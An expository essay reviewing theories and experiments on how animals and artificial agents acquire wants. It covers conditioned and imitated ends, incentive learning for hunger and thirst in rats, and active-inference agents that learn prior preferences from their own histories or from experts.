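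Some learned wants last longer than Harlow's objection suggests. Seligman's rats were still drinking more in the cage after 55 daily sessions without an injection, though in a further experiment the effect faded when the rats no longer went without water for an hour beforehand. Allport had pointed out that a single accident or battle can leave a person with a lifelong phobia. Extinguished responses can also return, so the learning may remain even after a response fades.

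Defenders can also reply that the rewards seldom stop outside the laboratory. Money keeps buying food, and a churchgoer keeps meeting friends at church. That may well be why such wants last, but the fixed-drive view also predicts that they will last as long as the rewards continue.

Rigoli draws evidence from human values, which people acquire largely in childhood and adolescence and then keep. He suggests that new ends may mostly form early in life and resist change afterwards. This would explain why these ends last, but the studies of stable values do not show that conditioning produced those values.

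### From cached value to reward function

Rigoli's theory is the most explicit current account of how conditioning could create an end. On this theory, Pavlovian learning first gives a neutral stimulus, such as a light, a cached value. When the animal later plans what to do, its reward function uses that cached value as the reward for the light, and the animal treats the light as good in itself.

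Suppose the light has a cached value of 6, and pressing a lever turns it on nine times out of ten but never brings sugar. A rat that wants only sugar and knows this should value the lever at 0. If the light itself now has a reward of 6, the lever is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the rat should press it.

Rigoli's main evidence is that rats worked for a light that signalled food, even after experimenters had made that food sickening. This is good evidence for the first step, because the light evidently had a value independent of the food's current value. It is weaker for the second step, because a cached value can reinforce lever pressing without any planning.

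An experiment could separate the two explanations. Rats would first learn that a chain turns on a light and a lever turns on a tone, at a time when neither the light nor the tone matters to them. The experimenter would then remove the chain and lever, pair the light with sugar, make the sugar sickening, and offer the rats both devices with the light and tone disconnected. A rat that preferred the chain from the first trial would have to be planning to get the light, since pulling the chain had never led to anything valuable.

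Rigoli considers another objection, that a cached value by definition cannot belong to a reward function. He answers that anyone who thinks a reward function can be learned must allow for this possibility. That is a fair answer to an objection about definitions, but it leaves open whether animals plan with cached values in this way.

New ends might also produce further ones, since a tone paired with the light can gain value even when no food follows. A long chain of such pairings could in principle connect food or comfort to remote goals. Researchers have not yet tested whether a rat will work for the tone after the food has lost its value.

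### Rewards, punishments and their absence

A cue can signal that something good or bad is coming, or that it is not. Rigoli combines these possibilities into four cases, some of which have much more support than others.

| What the cue signals | What the cue should become | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An innate reward is coming | An acquired reward | Rats press a lever for a light that has come before food | Whether the rats plan to get the light |
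| An innate punishment is coming | An acquired punishment | Rats avoid a lever that turns on a cue for shock; in a gambling task, people avoid options that come with a cue for punishment | Whether they avoid the cue itself or what it predicts |
| An expected punishment is not coming | An acquired reward | Animals prefer options that produce a signal of safety from shock | Whether they want the signal for itself |
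| An expected reward is not coming | An acquired punishment | Pigeons prefer a food cue alone to a food cue together with a cue for no food | Whether they dislike the added cue or expect less food |

On punishment, Rigoli adds that when a tone has come before a frightening light, rats still fear the tone after they have stopped fearing the light. He takes this as a sign that the tone has become bad in itself. But fear is a Pavlovian response, and the rats did not have to choose anything to avoid the tone, so the finding is only indirect evidence about their reward function.

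The pigeon experiment is the least convincing of the four. In the Rescorla-Wagner formula, a cue that signals no food lowers the summed value of the cues it appears with. The pigeons could therefore have preferred the food cue on its own because it was the better sign of food. Rigoli accepts that this case needs more research.

### Money and the cost of planning

Money is the most familiar candidate for a learned end. To explain its appeal, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that a stimulus becomes especially valuable if it has been paired with several kinds of innate reward, such as food and water, rather than just one. He called such stimuli generalised reinforcers and counted money, praise and school grades among them. Experiments have given the idea "at best modest support", in Rigoli's words.

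Rigoli has suggested instead that the number of settings matters. If he is right, money should be worth more to someone who has bought things in several towns' markets than to someone who has bought the same things in only one. Nobody has tested this systematically. Testing it with money would be hard because adults have used money in many places and can still spend it.

Rigoli thinks animals evolved to treat some stimuli as ends because planning takes a lot of computation. Suppose a plan has six steps with ten options at each step, which makes a million possible sequences. If the third step can bring in money, and the planner treats money as an end, it can stop there and consider only a thousand. Programmers use a similar method when they divide a long task into subgoals.

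Storing values does reduce the need for planning, but an agent can benefit from this without acquiring a new end. A chess program can look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the position is, even though its only goal is to win. If the rules changed so that losing the queen won the game, its designer would want it to discard its old estimates, and treating the queen as an end would be a disadvantage. The effort of planning explains why animals store values, but not why they would keep pursuing something that is no longer useful. Perhaps natural selection did not eliminate this mistake because things that lead to food today usually lead to food tomorrow.

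### Learning what to want from other people

People can learn what to want without being rewarded themselves. In an experiment Steven Arenson published in 1976, some children did a task and then saw a visual cue followed by a reward. Other children only watched this happen, and a control group saw neither the cue nor the reward. Later, both the rewarded children and the watchers were more likely than the controls to do something that produced the cue, even though no reward followed. Rigoli calls this vicarious conditioned reinforcement. The children may still have wanted the cue as a sign of the reward, since Arenson did not make the reward worthless before the test.

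Much other learning by observation concerns only the means to existing ends. Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children a film of someone attacking a doll and then being rewarded or punished. Children who saw the reward were more likely to attack the doll than children who had seen no film, and those who saw the punishment were less likely. The simplest explanation is that the children had learned what attacking a doll leads to.

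That explanation does not work for Bandura's earlier 1961 experiment, in which nobody rewarded or punished the model. Of its 72 nursery-school children, 24 watched an adult attack an inflatable doll, 24 watched an adult play quietly, and 24 watched no adult. When the children were later given a similar doll, boys who had watched a man attack the first one performed the same physically aggressive acts an average of 25.8 times, compared with 2.0 times for boys who had watched no adult.

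Psychologists usually explain such imitation by saying that children copy movements automatically, or that they copy people to bond with them or show that they belong. Rigoli thinks that neither explanation covers children who pursue the model's apparent goal when the model is no longer there. He proposes that people are disposed to adopt the ends they see others pursue, and calls this imitative incentive learning. On this account, the boys inferred that the man wanted to damage the doll and came to want to damage it too.

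The doll experiment is a poor test of the proposal. The man had left, but an experimenter stayed, working quietly at a desk, because some children would not stay in the room alone. The children could have hoped for her approval. They could also have learned only that hitting the doll was possible and permitted, and then enjoyed doing it.

Later studies come closer to isolating the process, though Rigoli finds alternative explanations for most of them. Garvert and colleagues asked people to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, then to choose for a partner and learn what the partner preferred. Afterwards, people's own choices had moved towards the partner's. But participants received feedback on every choice they made for the partner, and that feedback may itself have acted as reward and punishment.

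In a study by Najar and colleagues, participants chose between two symbols that paid money with different probabilities, and sometimes watched someone else choose between the same symbols without seeing the result. They became more likely to choose the symbol the other person had chosen. Rigoli points out that they might have taken the other person's choice as a clue to which symbol paid better, in which case they had learned a means of getting money rather than acquired a new end.

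An experiment by Aarts and colleagues gives some evidence against imitative incentive learning. Participants read about someone trying to earn money and then had a chance to earn some themselves. The story made them try harder only if they already cared about money, so it apparently activated an existing goal rather than creating one. But a single story may be too little to give anyone a new end, and a later meta-analysis found the evidence for this kind of "goal contagion" inconclusive.

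Rigoli's best evidence comes from an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. The children first received a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task, and the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children were doing to earn them. When they went back to earning discs, their performance improved. Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end, because the children had never seen it lead to anything else they wanted.

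This is stronger evidence than the imitation of violence, because the discs were clearly unimportant to the children beforehand. But a child who sees others collecting discs may suspect that they can be exchanged for something, or may want whatever the others have. Experimenters could test the first possibility by showing the children that the discs cannot be exchanged for anything, then checking whether the children still work to get them.

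### Culture and abstract values

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, note that people are more likely to copy someone who resembles them, has high status or is good at the activity, and that children in particular copy people who mean to teach them. Rigoli and Lennon expect people to adopt ends from the same kinds of people.

Rigoli and Lennon's main example is the French serf of the High Middle Ages. A serf who disobeyed could expect his lord to punish him, so conditioning would have made obedience attractive in itself. He would also have seen other serfs obey, and heard tales in which people suffered or prospered. Rigoli and Lennon think he would have imitated other serfs more than nobles because nobles, despite their status, seemed to be a different kind of person. In modern Western societies, where people regard each other as equals, the poor may be more inclined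 to want what the rich want.

Under the theory, values also change when a society's laws or economy change, because different behaviour then brings rewards and punishments, and conditioning pushes people towards new values. Imitation slows the change because people are still copying others who hold the old values. The idea is plausible, but the example of the serf illustrates it without testing it. Rigoli and Lennon's list of what he experienced and what he came to value is hypothetical, and a serf who obeyed only to avoid punishment would have behaved in much the same way.

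Obedience is also abstract, unlike a light or a plastic disc. Conditioning experiments use things that an animal or a child can see or hear, and nobody can pair "respecting tradition" with food in the same way. Rigoli suggests that people come to value abstract things by generalising. Someone's family might approve when she attends religious services, wears traditional clothes and defers to her parents, until she values each of these for itself. Her brain might then infer that they all show respect for tradition, and she would begin to pursue that in situations where nobody had rewarded her for it.

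Rigoli acknowledges that this step from concrete to abstract values is conjecture. No experiment has shown that conditioning can turn an abstract idea into an end, and he does not specify how the brain would choose among the many things the three activities have in common. The same woman might conclude that she values pleasing her family, which is close to the innate social reward she started with.

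## The view that hunger and thirst must learn what to want

Hull and Rigoli disagree about whether money can become an end, but both treat food and water as rewards that evolution supplied. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and Thomas Burton think animals have to learn a good deal even about those. They think an animal can have a need without knowing what will satisfy it, so a young rat short of water has to learn that water helps. Edward Tolman, an American psychologist, had argued much the same in 1949. He called the learned attachment of a need to an object a cathexis, and *Motivational control of goal directed action* compares incentive learning to it.

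Through two kinds of learning, an animal comes to want particular things when it is hungry or thirsty. In evaluative conditioning, it learns to associate the taste, smell or sight of something with the need it relieves. In instrumental incentive learning, it eats or drinks something in a particular bodily state and learns how much effort that food or drink is worth in that state.

### How young rats come to look for food and water

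A hungry dog salivates the first time it has meat in its mouth, but it starts to salivate at the sight or smell of meat only later. Burton and Balleine explain this with central motivational states, which are hypothetical brain systems that each respond to one kind of event, such as the arrival of nutrients or fluid. Going without food makes the nutrient system easier to activate. When meat activates it, the dog associates the look, smell and taste of the meat with that activity, and afterwards the sight of meat is enough to make the dog salivate. If they are right, Pavlov's dogs had learned to value food before he rang a bell.

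The best evidence for this view comes from animals that have never been hungry or thirsty before. Burton and Balleine describe a study by Robert Moll in which young rats deprived of food for the first time ate much less than they needed, but quickly learned to eat more as they encountered the food again. Mark Changizi and colleagues found that hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten when hungry. The same was true of thirst and water.

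Research on thirst separates swallowing water from seeking it. Myers and Hall (2001) report in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course* that dehydrated two-day-old rats swallow more of the water an experimenter puts in their mouths. But dehydrated rats do not head straight for water until well after weaning, and normally only after experience with dry food. *The Acquisition of an Appetite* reports that shielding young rats from dehydration delayed this behaviour, and that a single pairing of water with dehydration could establish it.

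Myers and Hall also found that the experience that matters is starting to drink while dehydrated. Neither dehydration nor familiarity with water was enough on its own. Rats with this experience drank a larger share of their water early in a later test, but they did not drink more in total. They had apparently learned to go to the water promptly, while something else determined how much they drank.

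Young rats' immaturity cannot fully explain the findings on thirst, since one experience made such a difference, but it could explain more of the findings on hunger. In *Effects of hydrational state on ingestion in infant rats*, either milk or salt water reduced how much deprived six-day-old pups later took in, which suggests that they had been dehydrated rather than hungry. At 15 days, only milk had this effect. A very young pup that ignores food may therefore not yet be hungry in the adult sense.

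### Flavours and nutrients

Adult rats learn to like new flavours in a similar way. An experimenter deprives a rat of something it needs, such as calories, sodium or calcium, then lets it taste a new flavour and supplies what is missing. The procedure works even if the nutrients go straight into the stomach, the small intestine or a vein, so the rat cannot be responding to how they taste. Anthony Sclafani has done much of this research. Burton and Balleine report that rats trained this way become much more willing to drink the flavour than rats that received the flavour and the nutrients at separate times.

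When these rats later taste the flavour alone, they also make more of the mouth movements that accompany eating. This suggests that the flavour has become more pleasant, and is not just a sign that calories are coming. But the response depends on the rats being deprived, so need still affects how attractive the flavour is.

These results can be reconciled with the finding that animals get little reward from food that bypasses the mouth if nutrients in the gut are a poor goal in themselves but can make a flavour a good one. Berridge describes rats that would not press a bar for nutrients delivered to the stomach or for a taste of saccharin, but would press for the two together. Even where rats did work for nutrients in the stomach, they earned only about 30 percent of their normal calories.

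Evidence is mixed on whether animals come to value a flavour more if they are hungrier when they eat it. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, cite an experiment in which rats later preferred a flavour they had eaten when hungrier. In *Taste Preferences and Aversions Based upon Rats' Internal Deprivation State*, rats preferred the flavour they had eaten when less hungry, perhaps because they associated the other one with the unpleasantness of severe hunger. Elizabeth Capaldi and colleagues found that rats preferred the flavour they had eaten when hungrier if the food was unsweetened, but not if it was sweetened.

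### Chilli and bitter vegetables

People also learn to enjoy foods they dislike at first, and chilli is the classic example. In 1980 the psychologists Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller published a study of chilli eaters in the United States and a Mexican village. People seemed to come to like chilli by eating gradually larger amounts of it. They still felt the burn and enjoyed the same sensation that put other people off, so they had not simply lost feeling in their mouths.

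Flavour–nutrient learning could explain this, since the burn comes with a filling meal. So could the company and approval of other people at the table, which would fit Rigoli's account of conditioning and imitation. Rozin also suggested that people enjoy the burn because it feels dangerous but they know it is harmless, as with a roller coaster. Nutrients are probably not the whole explanation, because Rozin found that the village's dogs and pigs, which regularly ate leftovers with chilli in them, did not come to prefer spicy food. If approval or excitement accounts for most of the liking, the taste for chilli is still clearly acquired, but it is a poor example of hunger acquiring a new object.

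The evidence from bitter vegetables is ambiguous in a different way. As evidence that tastes are innately good or bad, *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* cites a study in which the taste and texture of vegetable juice produced stronger responses in students than in older adults, including in a brain region that represents unpleasant stimuli. A dislike of bitterness may well be innate, but that does not explain why it is weaker in older people. They may have learned to like vegetables over decades of eating them, or their sense of taste may have dulled.

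### What a reward is worth in a different state

Instrumental incentive learning concerns animals that already know a food or drink but have never had it in their current state of hunger or thirst. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) recount an experiment by Dickinson and Gerard Dawson in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, or the reverse. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and tested them without rewards. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not, but the rats favoured the action that had produced sugar water only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty.

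Something similar happens to people, at least young children. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes children who become grumpy rather than hungry after missing a meal, and who are astonished at the first bite by how much they wanted the food.

Lopez and colleagues studied the change from thirsty to sated. For six days, 32 rats alternated between having free access to water and going 22.5 hours without it. Half tasted a flavoured, nutritious solution on their thirsty days and half on their sated days. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that solution. The day after training ended, the experimenters tested half of each group thirsty and the other half after they had drunk their fill of water. They recorded how often the rats pressed the lever when it delivered nothing.

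| State when the rats first tasted the solution | State during the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107 |
| Sated | Sated | 40 |

Being sated reduced pressing only in rats that had already drunk the solution while sated. The 107 percent is surprisingly high, but with about eight rats per group it did not differ reliably from the figures for the thirsty rats.

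Habit cannot easily explain the result, because all the groups had the same training on the lever and had tasted the solution before they saw the lever. A general change in excitement cannot easily explain it either. In another experiment, 36 rats each tasted one solution when thirsty and a different one when sated, then learned to press a lever for one and pull a chain for the other. When the rats were later sated, they cut back more on the action that had earned the solution they had tasted while sated.

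Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same pattern in the other direction. They trained 28 rats that had plenty of water, then made half of them thirsty for the test. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Once the lever started delivering the solution again, thirsty rats pressed at a high rate with or without that experience. The inexperienced rats evidently liked the solution when they got it, but thirst had not led them to expect that they would.

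Depriving rats of water also makes them hungry, so the rats in the thirst experiments may have learned about the solutions' calories rather than their water. Lopez and Paredes-Olay reply that the thirsty rats pressed more than the sated ones once the solution was available again. This does not rule out the calorie explanation, because the thirsty rats were probably hungrier too. But that explanation does not apply to experiments that change only hunger. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that rats trained while hungry keep pressing for pellets when less hungry, unless they have eaten the pellets in that state. Burton and Balleine list similar findings for warmth, sex and the effects of drugs.

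### When an animal need not taste first

*Chapter 9 Summary*, from an Oxford University Press textbook, states that hunger and thirst affect instrumental behaviour only if the animal has had a chance to learn the reward's value in that state. Several experiments suggest this is too strong. Lopez and Paredes-Olay discuss one by Shipley and Colwill, in which rats trained when hungry favoured the action that earned sugar water as soon as they were thirsty. Rats that had already drunk sugar water when thirsty showed no stronger preference for that action.

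Lopez and Paredes-Olay suggest that the weak sugar solution tasted enough like water for the rats to generalise from what they knew about water. This is plausible, since their own solutions contained lemon or quinine and more sugar. However, the theory becomes hard to refute if any unexpected success can be explained by earlier experience with a similar drink. An experimenter could test their explanation by varying how closely the reward resembles water. If it is right, rats should need less experience with rewards that taste more like water.

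Balleine and Dickinson had found that rats made sick after drinking sugar water kept pressing a lever for it until they had tasted it again. In a second exception, Robert Rescorla found that pairing a food with sickness just once made rats perform the action that earned the food less often, even though they had not tasted it again. One difference was that Balleine and Dickinson's rats, unlike Rescorla's, had to push open a panel to reach the reward, so the lever was one step further from it.

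That step seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment by Balleine, rats that had only eaten the pellets when hungry went on pressing the lever when they were full, but did not go on to open the panel. Rats trained when full pressed slowly when hungry but kept opening the panel to check for food.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) tested this with 16 thirsty rats. Half learned to pull a chain and then press a lever to get sugar water, and half learned the opposite order. After one session with sugar water, half of the rats immediately received an injection that made them sick, and the others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately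 performed the second action less.

In a second experiment, all 16 rats received the injection immediately. The next day half of them tasted the sugar water again and the others got plain water. Tasting the sugar water reduced how often the rats pulled the chain but did not change how often they pressed the lever, which they were already avoiding.

Balleine and colleagues think two processes are at work. The lever is so closely tied to the sugar that it acts as a Pavlovian cue. The pull of such cues changes as soon as the reward becomes more or less desirable, so hungry or thirsty animals respond to them without having to learn anything new. Robinson and Berridge (2013) found that even a cue for disgustingly salty water attracted rats as soon as they lacked salt. But the rat's response to the chain depends on what it has learned from experience about the sugar's value as a goal.

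Burton and Balleine also consider a simpler explanation with one process. In this explanation, the chain brings to mind only the vaguer features of the sugar, which sickness affects less until the rat tastes it again. Evidence from brain lesions counts against this. Damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, stopped Pavlovian cues from boosting actions but left rats sensitive to devaluation. Damage to another part had the opposite effect. Burton and Balleine conclude that animals have several separate systems for assigning value, so they doubt theories, such as active inference, that describe all behaviour with one principle.

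Dickinson once had the same experience as his rats. According to the LessWrong essay, he ate watermelon one afternoon in Sicily, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He began to feel ill only when he came close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth.

Neuroscientists have begun to trace how bodily needs affect value in the brain. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reported incentive learning in mice that became hungrier after training, and linked the updating of value to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In a December 2025 study, *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, 11 mice learned that one tone meant food and another meant water, and were then tested when they lacked only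 one of the two. Their dopamine neurons' response to each tone depended on their current need. But the mice had been short of both food and water during training, so they had already eaten when hungry and drunk when thirsty. To find out whether the neurons' response depends on incentive learning, researchers would have to train mice that had never drunk when thirsty.

### What remains innate

A defender of fixed drives can accept nearly all of these findings. Something must make sugar water good the first time a thirsty rat drinks it, or the rat would learn nothing from drinking it. The LessWrong essay argues that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem do this. On this view, the learning parts of the brain only predict how those circuits will respond, and they predict badly in an unfamiliar state. In terms of the Rescorla-Wagner formula, learning changes the rat's estimate of R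 for a sip of sugar water during thirst, but not R itself.

This is a good answer, and Burton and Balleine can accept it because they agree that some responses to contact with food are unlearned. But it changes what counts as innate. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, estimates that genes specify about 100 primary rewards and punishments, including pain, pleasant touch and the taste of food when hungry. Sweetness probably belongs on such a list, because very young rat pups react differently to different tastes before they could have learned to. A food pellet does not belong on it, because its smell and appearance, and probably much of its flavour, become attractive through learning, just as a light does when it comes before sugar.

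Rigoli classes food as an innate reward, but accepts that animals must learn in which states it is more desirable. The evidence suggests going further and using "innate" only for what the body can recognise without experience, such as sweetness or the arrival of nutrients in the gut. Particular foods would then be acquired incentives, although every healthy animal acquires them.

Balleine's findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that animals *plan* with fixed drives. In Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic theory, food that rewards a hungry animal punishes a full one. A rat that knew the food and planned with this rule would stop pressing as soon as it was full, but Balleine's rats went on pressing as if they were still hungry. The rule may describe how good the food is when the rat eats it, but the rat has to eat the food while full before it can plan with the lower value.

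## Active inference and preferences learned from an agent's own history

Hull, Rigoli and Balleine all start with something that is already good for an animal, such as sweetness, safety or relief from hunger, and disagree about how other things come to share its value. Active inference does not need this starting point, because the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues treat preferences as a kind of expectation, and an agent can learn what to expect without reward. Simulated agents of this kind have learned to prefer holes in the ice, grey walls and an arm with no sticker on it.

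### Preferences as probabilities

The theory starts from surprise. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define the surprise of an outcome o, in nats, as −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability the agent gives to o. An outcome with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6. An agent can reduce surprise by improving its model of the world so that it predicts better, or by acting to bring about what it expects.

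In active inference, an agent has two probability distributions. The forecast describes what will probably happen if the agent follows a given plan. The prior preference is the same for every plan and assigns high probability to the outcomes that the agent acts to bring about. The agent needs both because, with only a forecast, it could avoid surprise by correctly predicting its own starvation. For example, a forager may forecast that it will find nothing if it goes north, while its prior preference makes food almost certain, so it goes south.

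A prior preference can serve as a reward function, because the logarithm of a preferred probability behaves like a reward. If the prior preference makes one outcome 7.4 times as probable as another, the agent prefers it by ln 7.4, or about 2 nats. Sajid and colleagues gave matching preferences and rewards to an active-inference agent and a reinforcement-learning agent that also tracked its uncertainty. On a small navigation task with a goal to reach and a hole to avoid, the active-inference agent scored 99.5 out of 100 and the reinforcement-learning agent scored 99.8.

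### Expected free energy

To choose between plans, the agent calculates the expected free energy of each one and favours plans for which it is low. For a single future step, the formula is

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + E_Q(s | π)[H[P(o | s)]].

Here π is the plan, o is an outcome and s is a state of the world that the agent cannot observe directly. Q(o | π) is the forecast and P(o | C) is the prior preference. The first term, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far the forecast departs from the preference and is zero when they match. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty, H, about which outcome a state will produce. It is high in a dark room, where many different states look the same to the agent. For a longer plan, the agent adds up G over the steps.

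The same quantity can be written another way:

G(π) = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain).

Active-inference researchers call these two quantities extrinsic value and epistemic value. An agent that minimises G therefore seeks both what it prefers and what it can learn from, so its designer does not have to add a separate bonus for exploring.

Suppose an agent's prior preference gives a green tile a probability of 9/13, and a red tile and a blue tile 2/13 each.

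| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to lead to green | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Certain to lead to red | 1.87 | 0 | 1.87 |
| Leads to the colours in the preferred proportions, and the colour reveals a hidden fact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leads to the colours in the preferred proportions, purely by chance | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

An agent that only maximised reward would always take the guaranteed green tile. The active-inference agent prefers a mixture of colours if it can learn something from them. If the colours come up purely by chance, there is nothing to learn, and the guaranteed green tile is again the best plan.

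### Learning preferences by counting

In most of this research, the designer specifies the agent's prior preference in advance. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that this is necessary because active-inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do. They mention work by Sajid and colleagues as an exception.

That exception relies on counting. The agent keeps a count for each outcome and starts every count at 1, so at first it has no preference. Each time an outcome occurs, the agent adds a fixed amount, the learning rate, to its count. The preferred probability of an outcome is then its share of the total. (In statistical terms, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.)

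Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the agent sees green eight times, red once and blue once. The counts go from (1, 1, 1) to (9, 2, 2), which gives the preferences in the table. The agent now prefers green to red by ln(9/2), or about 1.5 nats. Nothing rewarded it for seeing green. It may simply have started in a part of the room where most tiles were green.

A preference of 1.5 nats can outweigh curiosity. The agent would not accept red instead of green to learn the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, because that answer is worth only ln 2, or 0.7 nats. It would accept red to learn the answer to a question with five equally likely answers, which is worth 1.6 nats.

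In the Rescorla–Wagner formula, a light gains value only if something good follows it. Under the counting rule, the green tile gains value just by appearing, and the agent then seeks it as an end, not as a way to obtain anything else. Rigoli's theory also lets an agent acquire ends, but only if a reward or another person starts the process.

### Agents that learned to seek holes

Sajid and colleagues tested this on a frozen lake of nine squares, one with a Frisbee and one with a hole. The agent started in a corner and had up to 15 moves. When it could learn about the lake but had no preferences and could not acquire any, it explored efficiently, without returning to squares it had already visited.

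They then fixed the agent's knowledge of the lake and let its preferences change. In ten runs, the agent came across the hole first. It could not climb out, so it observed the hole at every remaining step and came to prefer holes. In another ten, it kept ending up with the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When the agent could learn about both the lake and its own preferences, it explored at first because every square offered information. After five trials, it went straight to the hole.

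Sajid and colleagues consider the hole-seeking agent a success by the theory's standards, because it has settled into a consistent way of behaving and can keep it up. It can do so only because falling into the hole does it no harm. A rat that came to prefer a hole without food would not keep up the habit for long.

### Pepper

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) extended the method, which they call Pepper, to agents that see images. Neural networks first learned a model of the environment from random movements. The researchers then froze the networks and let only the counts change, so any later change in an agent's behaviour in the same environment had to come from its preferences.

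Pepper has two loops. In the inner loop, which runs at every step of an episode, the agent infers what state it is in, uses its current preferences to calculate expected free energy, takes the best action and stores what happens. The outer loop runs when the episode ends. The agent adds its stored experiences to the counts and uses the new preferences in the next episode. Its experiences therefore affect its preferences, which affect what it experiences next.

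Some agents counted states, the networks' internal summaries of a situation. Others counted the signals that would normally serve as rewards, which Pepper treats like any other observation. The researchers put both kinds on a frozen lake with an extra "sub-goal" tile and no reward for reaching the goal. They ran 50 episodes with each of 10 random seeds at five levels of volatility. The map never changed (0 percent), or changed every 40 steps (25 percent), every 20 (50 percent), every 10 (75 percent) or every step (100 percent).

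Exploration was measured by the Hausdorff distance between an agent's routes in different episodes. This is the greatest distance from any point on one route to the nearest point on the other. It is higher when the agent keeps going to new places than when it repeats its routes.

Agents that counted states explored most at 50 percent volatility. When the map stayed the same, they kept meeting the same states, grew more certain that they preferred them, and stayed in a small part of the lake. Changes to the map brought new states, which spread the counts more thinly, so the agents took long routes away from their starting point. At 100 percent volatility, their behavior was repetitive again. They had learned to prefer two locations and went directly to one of them, however the map changed.

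Sajid and colleagues see this last result as evidence that the agents can ignore meaningless change. This is reasonable, but counting does not explain the whole pattern. Agents that could not learn preferences also began to explore when the map became volatile, because they had more uncertainty to resolve. The measure is also limited, because an agent that wandered at random would score highly.

The agents that counted reward signals developed less distinctive preferences. Neutral tiles made up most of the lake, so they gained the most counts, though some agents came to prefer the sub-goal. Sajid and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a rich set of categories to acquire distinctive preferences.

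They also tested Pepper in a simulated 3D room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles, which the agents saw as 32 by 32 pixel images. Both kinds of agent came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and an agent that started next to a wall would stay there. The researchers give three reasons: the counts for grey walls rose quickly, the room had few different states, and the networks accurately predicted what the agent would see.

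Sajid and colleagues advise against using Pepper where someone needs to control the agent's behaviour, as in a self-driving car, because without a reward function a designer has no clear way to tell the agent what to do.

### The sticker on the arm

Infants reach for things that touch their bodies even when nobody rewards them for it. Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, suggest that infants learn how their bodies usually feel and look, and act when they sense something different. The self-prior is a learned preference for the combinations of sensations that have been common in the agent's past.

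Kim and colleagues built two versions of the agent. The simpler one uses small tables. It starts by treating every observation as equally likely, records how often each occurs, and already knows exactly what its actions do. The other uses deep neural networks to handle continuous sensations, and must learn both what is normal and how its body and surroundings work. The agent first gained experience without a sticker. When one appeared on its left arm, it reached for the sticker with its right hand, though it was neither rewarded nor instructed to do so.

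Under the counting rule, an agent that starts with counts of 1 for a bare arm and 1 for a sticker, then observes a bare arm 98 times, prefers the bare arm by ln 99, or 4.6 nats. If a sticker then stays on for 98 observations, the counts become equal and the preference disappears. An infant that worked this way would get used to a sticker it could not remove.

The simulation shows that a learned sense of what is normal can produce reaching, but not that infants reach for this reason. They may be curious about something new. A better test would be to take a bracelet off an infant who had always worn one. A curious infant would examine its bare wrist, while an infant who preferred the familiar would look for the bracelet.

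### Preferences from experts, goals and bodily needs

An agent can also learn its preferences from someone else's history. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) had agents learn from skilled performances of three standard control tasks. In one task, a car has to back away from its goal before it can reach it. A neural network learned from 5,000 pairs of successive observations to predict what an expert would probably observe next, given the current observation. The agent used this prediction as its prior preference.

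Shin and colleagues compared this with a handwritten preference that simply favoured the goal. On the car task, agents with the handwritten preference learned little, because it discouraged them from backing away from the goal. Agents with the expert's preferences did much better. They also outperformed an established method of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from behaviour, on both tasks used for that comparison. Direct imitation of the expert's actions did about as well on the car task and better on a pole-balancing task.

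How often a state occurs is a better guide to its desirability when the agent learns from an expert, because experts tend to visit states that help them. But the method does not distinguish what the expert wants from what it has to do to get it. The expert backs the car away only to reach the goal, but the learner comes to prefer backing away at that point. Given a shortcut to the goal, the expert would take it, while the learner might still back away.

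Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, start with a goal and a reward and learn how desirable each observation is on the way there. Their rule is

c(now) ← (1 − η) × c(now) + η × exp(r) × c(next),

where c is the desirability of an observation, r is the reward and η is a learning rate that falls over time. Say each step costs 1 unit of reward and the goal has a desirability of 1. Along a fixed route, desirability settles at 0.37 one step from the goal, 0.14 two steps away and 0.05 three steps away. The agent converts these numbers into a prior preference and can then find its way by heading for more desirable places.

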